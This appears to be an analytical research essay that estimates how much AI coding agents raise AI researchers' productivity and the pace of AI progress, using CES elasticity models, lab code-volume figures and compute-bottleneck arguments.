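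In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain from AI was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. On one of the value questions, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

The gap between speed and value was smaller than METR had expected. It was thinking of cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Even if nothing else became faster, the academic could report a speedup of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even though the website contributes little to their research.

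Asking about value doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. METR looked more closely at seven respondents who each gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this was a gain in quantity more than in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

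This distinction may explain much of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026. If agents made coding eight times faster, a fourfold speedup on the old work would require coding to have taken up 86% of staff time, the implausible share calculated earlier. If staff were instead thinking of the work they do now, coding would only have to take up 43% of their current time, which is much easier to believe. Anthropic asked about the old work, but that is hard to imagine for someone who has used agents every day for months.

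### When is extra work progress?

Researchers gain a lot when they become able to run an important experiment, even if they never did such work before. Cunningham suggests testing the value of new work by making tasks take slightly longer again. For example, people might have to solve web puzzles for five minutes before each request to an AI. Any request they then dropped would have had a net benefit worth at most five minutes of their time. The test would miss some benefits that people don't foresee, such as a small repair that saves colleagues time for years.

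In research, the most important extra work is testing more ideas. Suppose a lab used to test ten ideas a month, of which one worked, and faster coding lets it test forty. If the thirty additional ideas succeed equally often, the lab finds four improvements a month instead of one, a fourfold gain provided that it has the computing power and the improvements don't overlap. But researchers usually try their most promising ideas first. If only 2% of the additional ideas work, they add 0.6 improvements a month, and the gain is 1.6-fold.

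The result therefore depends on how well researchers could already tell good ideas from bad ones. If they judged well, the ideas they set aside are mostly poor, and testing them adds little. Rebound is worth most when researchers were mostly guessing, because the ideas they set aside are then about as good as the ones they tried. In that case, it makes good sense to run many agents on different approaches to one problem, as a researcher in Anthropic's 2025 interviews did.

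Counts of experiments can't show which of these is closer to the truth. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown, and the company expected overall progress to lag behind such counts. One would need to know how often the additional experiments led to something the lab kept.

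## Can more code make up for limits elsewhere in a researcher's work?

Suppose the researcher in the running example wants to know which of twenty training settings works best. She could think about it for a morning and test the two most promising, or she could have an agent write the code to test all twenty. The extra code would replace some of her thinking. But if she is waiting for a decision on whether her method goes into the next model, more code won't help. The value of her eightfold coding speedup therefore depends on how much of her other work more code can replace.

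The *elasticity of substitution* is economists' measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are both special cases of a general formula that contains this elasticity.

### One formula for both laws

Let x be the amount of code the researcher produces relative to what she produced before AI, and y the same ratio for everything else she does. Before AI, both are 1. A *production function* is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into the value of the result. The standard one with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, is

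$$V = \left[p\,x^{\rho} + (1-p)\,y^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here p is the share of time that originally went to coding, and σ is the elasticity. As σ approaches 1, V approaches x^p · y^(1−p), which economists call the *Cobb-Douglas* function. When p = 1/2, this is √(xy), the square root from METR's example of documents and code changes.

The researcher's day has a fixed length. If coding goes s times faster, producing x times as much code takes px/s of her day, and the other work takes (1 − p)y. The two must add up to 1. Under that constraint, she produces the most value when

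$$\frac{x}{y} = s^{\sigma}$$

This is probably the easiest way to understand σ. If coding becomes eight times faster and σ is 0, she keeps code and other work in their old proportion. If σ is 1, she produces eight times as much code for each unit of other work, so she divides her time as before. If σ is 2, she produces 64 times as much code for each unit of other work, and has to cut back on the other work to do so. Putting the best mix back into the production function gives her uplift:

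$$U = \left[p\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-p)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

With σ = 0, this formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it approaches s^p, which is 2.83 in the running example. With σ = 2, it is ps + (1 − p), which has the same form as Gustafson's formula but uses the old time share instead of the new one. The table shows the results for a researcher who used to code for half the day and now codes eight times faster.

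| Elasticity | Share of the day she now codes | Code produced | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.8 times | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4.2 times | 2.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 times | 2.83 |
| 2 | 89% | 14.2 times | 4.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 15.8 times | 5.70 |

If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is below 1, a researcher's uplift has a ceiling however fast coding becomes, while at 1 or above there is no ceiling. For someone who used to spend half their time coding, the ceiling is 2x at an elasticity of 0, 4x at 0.5 and 32x at 0.8.

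### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic hasn't published its researchers' elasticity or their true coding speedup, but it has published how much code they merge. In a note from July 2026, Kwa works backwards from that. Call the increase in code M. In the CES model,

$$M = \frac{s^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

For any assumed elasticity, one can find the coding speedup that would produce M = 8 and then calculate the uplift. Kwa assumes that researchers used to code half the time, that AI doesn't speed up anything else, and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. These are some of the results:

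| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

As the elasticity increases from 0.5 to 3, the uplift rises only from 2.75 to 3.07. Over the same range, a fixed eightfold speedup gave uplifts from 2.2 to 5.7.

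The estimate is stable because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they must code enormously faster, which frees most of their old coding hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day. Much of the extra code then comes from extra hours, so the speedup in coding must be modest.

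The cancellation is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, Kwa derives the approximation

$$\Delta \ln U \approx p(1-p)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the uplift as the elasticity σ moves away from 1. The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is 0.08, so changing σ by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%.

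We can also use the eightfold increase in code to estimate a lower bound on the elasticity. It can't be zero, because a researcher who needed other work in a fixed proportion to code could at most double both. Kwa also rejects 0.3, since it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. If coding has become less than 23 times faster and still takes up more than 17% of their time, the elasticity is at least 0.5. On these assumptions, Amdahl's law underestimates the value of faster coding at Anthropic.

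A second model lets AI speed up some code more than other code. It divides coding into low-stakes work, such as a script for a one-off plot, and high-stakes work, such as code for a large experiment. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes coding becomes 27 times faster, high-stakes coding becomes 3 times faster. In the model, the two kinds of code are also poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. If low-stakes code used to take up between 30% and 90% of coding time, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

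This second model has a small inconsistency. The weights Kwa uses to value the two kinds of code match the time shares he assumes only when the old coding time was split evenly. With matching weights, the range is about 2.4 to 2.8, which doesn't change his conclusion.

Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. Speeding up other work as well would raise the uplift. For example, if everything besides coding went 1.3 times faster, the uplift in the simple model would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

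### Is a line of code worth what it used to be?

All of this assumes that new code is as useful per line as old code. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift falls below 2 if useful code increases less than fourfold. So if half of the new code is padding, Kwa's conclusion is in doubt.

AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, an eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for length, and Kwa's second model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

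Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than a factor of two, because of the timing of the increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If code gets longer mainly when AI takes over from people, most of the lengthening should have happened before 2026. This argument is reasonable, though Kwa concedes that code may get even longer when people no longer have time to read it.

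One commenter on the note guessed that AI produces 50 to 100% more lines for similar functions, counting unnecessary tests and instruction files for agents. Another proposed measuring this by having an AI delete every unneeded line from samples of human and AI code, which Anthropic could do fairly easily.

Some of the extra code does something new but hardly matters for research, like METR's Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The CES model already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last, so it overstates the uplift only if people write even more low-value code than it predicts.

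Researchers might well spend too much time coding if they enjoy it. Writing code with agents can be more fun than coding used to be, and Kwa lists convenience and company policy as other reasons people may code too much. This matters a lot because the method infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it. As one commenter pointed out, the inference can run in either direction. Kwa trusts that researchers spend their time well and concludes that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. Someone more confident that code is a poor substitute would conclude that researchers are spending their time badly.

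Commenters also asked whose work the figure covers. Much of Anthropic's code goes into products such as Claude Code, and writing more of it may make sense for the company without speeding up research. Employees may also write more code because the number of lines is so visible. Someone who builds software with agents reported being able to test many more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before, which suggests that good ideas were the scarce input in that case.

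Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, found an uplift of 2 for a single researcher plausible, but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. The disagreement between roughly 1.6 and 2.5 is therefore mostly about the quality of the code rather than the elasticity.

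### The same calculation for 45 times as much code

The elasticity matters again at Anthropic's later figure of more than 45 times the 2024 volume of code per engineer. The following results come from Kwa's first model, but Kwa did not calculate them.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 45 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
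| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 96% | 12.2 |

The uplift now ranges from 3.7 to 12.2, because 45 is far from 7.39 and the two effects no longer cancel. Near an elasticity of 1, changing the elasticity by 0.1 shifts the uplift by about 9%.

Knowing how engineers spend their time would narrow the estimate. If they now spend between 17% and 83% of it coding, the model gives an uplift of about 4.8 to 9.4. That range is still wide, and even its lower end is above the median of 4 that Anthropic's research staff reported in March.

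It seems more likely that a line of code has lost value, or that the prospectus uses a different measure of code from the earlier figure, than that the uplift grew that much in half a year. With an elasticity of 1, an uplift of 4 corresponds to a sixteenfold increase in useful code. If the total volume of code grew 45-fold, nearly two thirds of it would then add nothing.

### Weak links

Research consists of many more than two tasks. If task i used to take a share p_i of the time and now goes s_i times faster, the formula becomes

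$$U = \left[\sum_i p_i\,s_i^{\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When σ is below 1, the slowest tasks matter most. Economists call these tasks *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A famous example is the rubber seal that failed in 1986 and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) define weak links in a growth model as an elasticity below 1.

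This is compatible with Kwa's estimate. With an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, Anthropic's engineers could write eight times as much code, and there would still be a ceiling on what faster coding alone could achieve. But an elasticity for a whole economy may not apply to one researcher's work.

Charles Jones often points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives a reason that also applies to research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

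Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends largely on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond to the time share, the task speedup and the elasticity. When bottlenecks are strong, modest help with more tasks can increase a researcher's uplift more than perfect help with one. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and a researcher used to spend half her time coding. Making coding instantaneous would give her an uplift of 4. If AI instead made coding only eight times faster, but did the same for enough other tasks to cover 80% of her old working time in total, her uplift would be 4.3.

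Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, uses a less pessimistic model, in which research productivity is the product of four factors, for generating questions, ideas and designs and for testing them. Oettl warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole pipeline, but in a product, doubling any factor doubles the result, however weak the others are. This may be realistic for improvements in quality, since a better question can make all later work more valuable, but it is less realistic for the number of questions, because a lab that asks twice as many and tests no more of them gains little.

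### How much could AI speed up other sciences?

Benjamin Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for faster research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic estimates that wide adoption of current AI could raise scientific output 2.02 times in statistics, 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry, with the same research budget. These estimates come from a model, not from observed gains.

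新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) adds that AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If those hours disappeared, Amdahl's law would give speedups of about 1.4 to 2.1 times. Anthropic's three estimates all fall in that range, so they don't require much substitution between tasks.

Gains are largest when little slow work remains. In Anthropic's model, if AI did all the non-physical work in a project, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in computing, mathematics and statistics, but only 3- to 4-fold in sciences such as biology and chemistry, where people spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup in those sciences to 2.5-fold, so something in the model must reduce the effect of the bottleneck. An elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3 would be enough to explain the difference, although the model's assumptions about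 costs may also contribute.

Applying these scenarios to AI research requires some care because the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials or for the quality of hypotheses. A frontier lab does little of the physical work that chemists do, but its experiments need expensive chips, and which experiments it runs matters a great deal.

How scientists use Claude also suggests where weak links might remain. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of research sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, though the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. 박정환 (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary of Anthropic's study, that gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of sessions. The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the sessions and chose the right task only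 69% of the time in a test on artificial transcripts. Low use doesn't prove that AI can't help, because scientists may prefer to have their own ideas, and a short conversation might produce a very good one.

A survey of over 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, offers some evidence of what happens when AI helps with only part of the work. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that extra hypotheses are a poor substitute for tests.

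Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 400 researchers received Claude Code for free. Within six months they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but submitted and posted about the same number of papers. This is consistent with writing, judgement or data delaying the projects. But six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, and the free access lasted only two months. AI use also differed only modestly between the groups. For example, 34% of those with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group.

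Economists and AI optimists often disagree about how much weak links matter. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this disagreement explains much of the gap between forecasts of enormous growth and economists' papers in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. But part of the dispute is about timing, since someone can accept that weak links are serious and still expect AI to remove them soon. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation to come earlier.

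### Can researchers skip the slow work?

Another reply to the weak-links argument is that people may not need to keep doing all the slow work. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, one commenter observed that a task can take up half of a company's time without being necessary. It may just have been worth doing at the old relative speeds. When other work becomes much faster, the company can do less of the slow task.

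Suppose the researcher used to think about each experiment for four hours and then code it for four. Half of her experiments gave a useful result, so each useful result took 16 hours on average. Without the thinking, only one in five would have been useful, and each useful result would have taken 20 hours of coding, so the thinking was worth her time.

Now the coding takes half an hour. If she still thinks for four hours, each useful result takes 9 hours, and she gets the familiar speedup of 1.78. If she skips the thinking, each useful result takes two and a half hours, because she needs five experiments at half an hour each. Her speedup is then 6.4, even though she thinks no faster than before. The CES formula would give about the same speedup with an elasticity of 4.

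This works so well because the example leaves out every other step. Suppose she also needs an hour to read and interpret the results of each experiment, however she chose it. Her best approach before AI would then take 18 hours per useful result. With faster coding and no planning, it would take seven and a half, so the speedup is only 2.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9. The extra hour per experiment removes most of the benefit of skipping four hours of planning.

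A slow task is therefore a bottleneck only if each further improvement requires the same amount of it. Planning may be optional for a test on a small model, but it is much harder to skip when a mistake could ruin a training run that takes weeks. When the researcher skips planning, she also needs five experiments per useful result instead of two, so each result takes two and a half times as much computing power.

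## How far does computing power for experiments limit the gain?

A researcher can save hours by skipping planning and running five experiments where two planned ones would have been enough, but the extra experiments use more chip time. Whether her lab gains from this depends on how scarce its chips are.

Labs need experiments because nobody can work out on paper whether, for example, a model gets better at mathematics when the hardest training texts come last. A good result on a small model isn't enough. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". So a lab tests a promising idea several times, using more computing power each time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most of what AI labs spend on computing goes to experiments.

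If researchers become faster and the computing cluster stays the same size, they will have more experiments ready than the cluster can run. Progress then speeds up by less than the researchers do.

### From one researcher's uplift to the lab's progress

In Greenblatt's model for Redwood Research, researcher uplift has an exponent of 0.55, experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, and algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. If experiment compute stays fixed, only researcher uplift changes the result.

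In a lab where everyone is like the researcher in the running example, each person's uplift is 1.78 if they keep their old mix of work, 2.83 if the elasticity between code and other work is 1, and at most 4.5. The last two columns use the other labour exponents that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall, with a labour exponent of 0.3 | Overall, with a labour exponent of 0.7 |
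|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| 4.5 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.38 | 2.24 |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, coding eight times faster speeds up overall progress by 25% to 86%. The exponent matters almost as much as the uplift. In the middle case, the speedup could be 24% to 71%, depending on the exponent.

In this model, halving experiment compute slows algorithmic progress by 27%, which is enough to cancel an uplift of 1.78. Coding agents also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between agents and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI models and compute for experiments as separate inputs to better algorithms.

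Scarce chips also weaken the case for skipping planning. In the version of that example where it takes an hour to read each result, the researcher got useful results 2.4 times faster than before AI if she stopped planning, and about 1.6 times faster if she kept doing it. But without planning, each useful result takes two and a half times as much computing power. Greenblatt's formula then gives an algorithmic progress multiplier of 1.07 without planning and 1.31 with it. So the lab would want her to plan, even though she gets more useful results per hour of her time if she doesn't.

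Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The formula also describes the pace of progress at one moment, and does not account for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances.

### How much uplift would double the pace of progress?

With Greenblatt's constants, overall progress doubles at an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt interprets the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as requiring about 8. The highest estimate, about 40, is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. The system card calls compute "a key ingredient" because researchers have to check promising ideas at scale, and estimates that a doubling would take roughly ten times the observed uplift of 4. With Greenblatt's constants, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

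Part of the gap comes from the labour exponent. If algorithmic progress makes up two thirds of all progress and the rest doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress must go 2.5 times as fast for the overall rate to double. That takes an uplift of 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, but 21 if it is 0.3. An uplift of 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, which isn't far outside Greenblatt's range.

Anthropic's survey figure of 4 may also not measure researcher uplift. If the true uplift was closer to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, a tenfold increase would bring it to 15.5, which implies an exponent of about one third. Greenblatt considered whether Anthropic merely expected its survey figure to reach 40 by the time progress doubled, and had no objection to that claim, but thought the company should have made clear what it meant.

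The two estimates may also refer to different kinds of doubling. Greenblatt's figure is for doubling the pace of AI research for a day, while Anthropic describes its threshold as roughly fitting two years of research into one. Anthropic expects the returns to research effort to diminish over time, so doubling the pace for a whole year is harder.

The last possibility is that extra researcher speed helps less and less when the cluster doesn't grow. Greenblatt's formula rules this out, because every doubling of uplift multiplies algorithmic progress by the same factor. The CES formula allows for it. With experiment compute fixed, and with Greenblatt's 0.55 as the weight on people, it becomes

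$$\text{algorithmic progress multiplier} = \left[0.55\,U^{\rho} + 0.45\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where U is researcher uplift and σ is now the elasticity between researchers and experiment compute. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ is 1. Greenblatt did not calculate the other rows of this table.

| Elasticity between researchers and experiment compute | Overall progress at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Highest overall progress at any uplift |
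|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | about 50 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | impossible | 1.8 |

The elasticity makes little difference at an uplift of 4, but it largely determines how much uplift a doubling would require. Anthropic's estimate fits an elasticity just above 0.55, and the AI Futures Project's fits about 0.7, although its model has many other parts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's description of its model, also says that further coding improvements matter less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity it used, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

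The row for 0.83 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, a value that the research organisation Forethought discusses in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Forethought calculates that, at this value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. If people and compute have equal weights, the ceiling is 2 to the power 5, or 32. A ceiling that high would hardly affect a lab whose researchers have become two or three times faster.

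### Can researchers stand in for chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from what labs spend. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. For each, they estimated research compute K, the number of employees H, the wage w and the price of compute r. A lab that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose amounts that satisfy

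$$\ln(K/H) = \sigma \ln(w/r) + \text{constant}$$

so σ measures how strongly labs shift from people to chips when chips become relatively cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. But researchers use compute to run experiments, and realistic experiments have become much larger as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute as the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

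The same history can support both results, as in this hypothetical lab. Chips become ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and the lab buys a hundred times as much research compute per researcher. Since the amount of compute rises much more than its price falls, compute seems to be a good substitute for people, with an elasticity of 2. But the lab's largest training run also becomes a hundred times bigger, so each researcher can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. Measured in full-size experiments, the elasticity is 0, because the lab keeps buying the same number per researcher despite the higher price, as if it couldn't manage with fewer.

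With Greenblatt's weights and an uplift of 2.83, algorithmic progress would be 1.92 times as fast if the elasticity were 2.58. If the elasticity were 0 and the lab previously had just enough experiments for its researchers, progress wouldn't speed up.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that most compute spending goes to experiments. The estimates wouldn't change if the ratio had always been higher than a third, but both could be wrong if it rose over time.

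If the first estimate described labs correctly, taking training compute into account shouldn't have changed it, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu report that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the first estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 would make people and chips weak complements.

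History is another reason to doubt that people and raw compute are strong complements. If the elasticity is 0.55 and Greenblatt's weights are right for today, then doubling the number of researchers at a lab with a thousandth as much experiment compute per researcher would have sped up algorithmic progress by well under 1%. Labs had far less compute per researcher ten years ago, and hiring good people still seemed to help them a great deal. But this argument doesn't work against the second specification. The largest training runs have grown along with research compute, so researchers may not be able to run many more full-size experiments now than they could then.

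*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. On the limited data available, compute would prevent AI from improving itself explosively through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is still unclear whether they do.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether the most important improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. The effect of moving the hardest mathematical texts to the end of training, for example, could easily differ between small and large models. A small model might learn nothing from those texts in any order, while a large one might benefit a lot from the new order. A lab that tried the idea only on small models would then reject it.

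*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the most direct evidence that some gains depend on scale. The paper, which the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter discusses, compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. When training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, meaning that the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute to do equally well. At 3 × 10^16 operations, the Transformer was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain would come from two innovations: the move to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

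This could limit the effect of faster research in two ways. Researchers need large experiments to recognise the best ideas, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from training ever larger models with the same few ideas, which faster researchers can't speed up. If half the progress that Greenblatt attributes to algorithms came from such scaling, faster research would speed up only a third of AI progress instead of two thirds. An uplift of 2.83 would then make overall progress 1.26 times as fast instead of 1.51, and doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 12 instead of 5.3.

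The evidence is thin, though. None of the experiments used more than about 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also left out *post-training*, the later stages in which labs teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

Better data is a rival explanation for the rapid gains. Labs now filter their training texts carefully and generate some of them with other models. The essay notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by innovations that depend on scale. If data is the main source of progress, faster researchers could achieve more without larger training runs, for example by building better practice environments for models. But gains from better data might also depend on scale. The essay tentatively concludes that both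 explanations are partly right and that compute bottlenecks are strong.

### Smaller and better experiments

Researchers can also try to learn more from the compute they have. In Greenblatt's formula, getting the same information from experiments half the size is equivalent to doubling experiment compute. Either change makes algorithmic progress 1.37 times as fast. For a lab with an uplift of 2.83, that is the same gain as raising the uplift to 5.

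Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current and former researchers at leading AI companies how far such improvements could go. In the March 2024 interviews, they imagined a lab where 30 AI copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster than a person, while compute for experiments and training grows as usual. Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one noted that there was already a backlog.

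The table shows some of their estimates. The last three columns are speedups in the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Progress in the imagined lab | If no experiment had bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
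| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in under 4 months | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 1.05 times | 1.10 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.20 times |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster progress, though the first researcher's answer for three years' worth of progress implies a speedup of only 1.5 times. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of about 4.7 times, well within that range, if one counts the thirtyfold speed and ignores the extra copies. The interviewees seem to disagree mostly about how much compute labs waste. One doubted that near-optimal experiments would be much better than those competent researchers already design. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing them better would help a lot.

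These were guesses by five people Forethought found through its own contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. They were also imagining AI that does a researcher's whole job. Faster coding alone would help less, and how much it helped would depend on the size of the experiment. The interviewees said that coding time typically limits small experiments, so faster coding could let researchers run many more of them. Large experiments gain much less because researchers usually fix the bugs at small scale first.

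Running more small experiments can't replace every large one. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tried it only on those early models might have concluded it was a bad idea.

Even if small experiments are informative, escaping the bottleneck would also require researchers to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from them, perhaps with the help of AI that chooses experiments well. Whitfill and Wu consider a lab that can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size. The lab can run a thousand times as many experiments, but if the ratio stays at a thousandth, the small experiments still grow as fast as the largest models.

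A lab could also shift towards research that needs little compute. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland expects this to speed up progress somewhat once labs have vast amounts of AI labour. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. It uses only a small fraction of a lab's compute, and a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips does. Greenblatt's exponents describe the mix of research that labs do now, so they may underestimate the gain at a lab that changes the mix.

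### What happens to spare chips

If chips are scarce, researchers should quickly find another use for any that become free. OpenAI had an unplanned test of this in August 2026. After early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by about 2%.

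Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, as one would expect if compute was limiting their work. But the figures don't show how useful the replacement experiments were. If they were nearly as valuable as the work on Astra, extra compute was still worth a lot to OpenAI, and the exponent on compute should be high. If researchers were just finding ways to use chips that would otherwise have sat idle, the exponent could be much lower.

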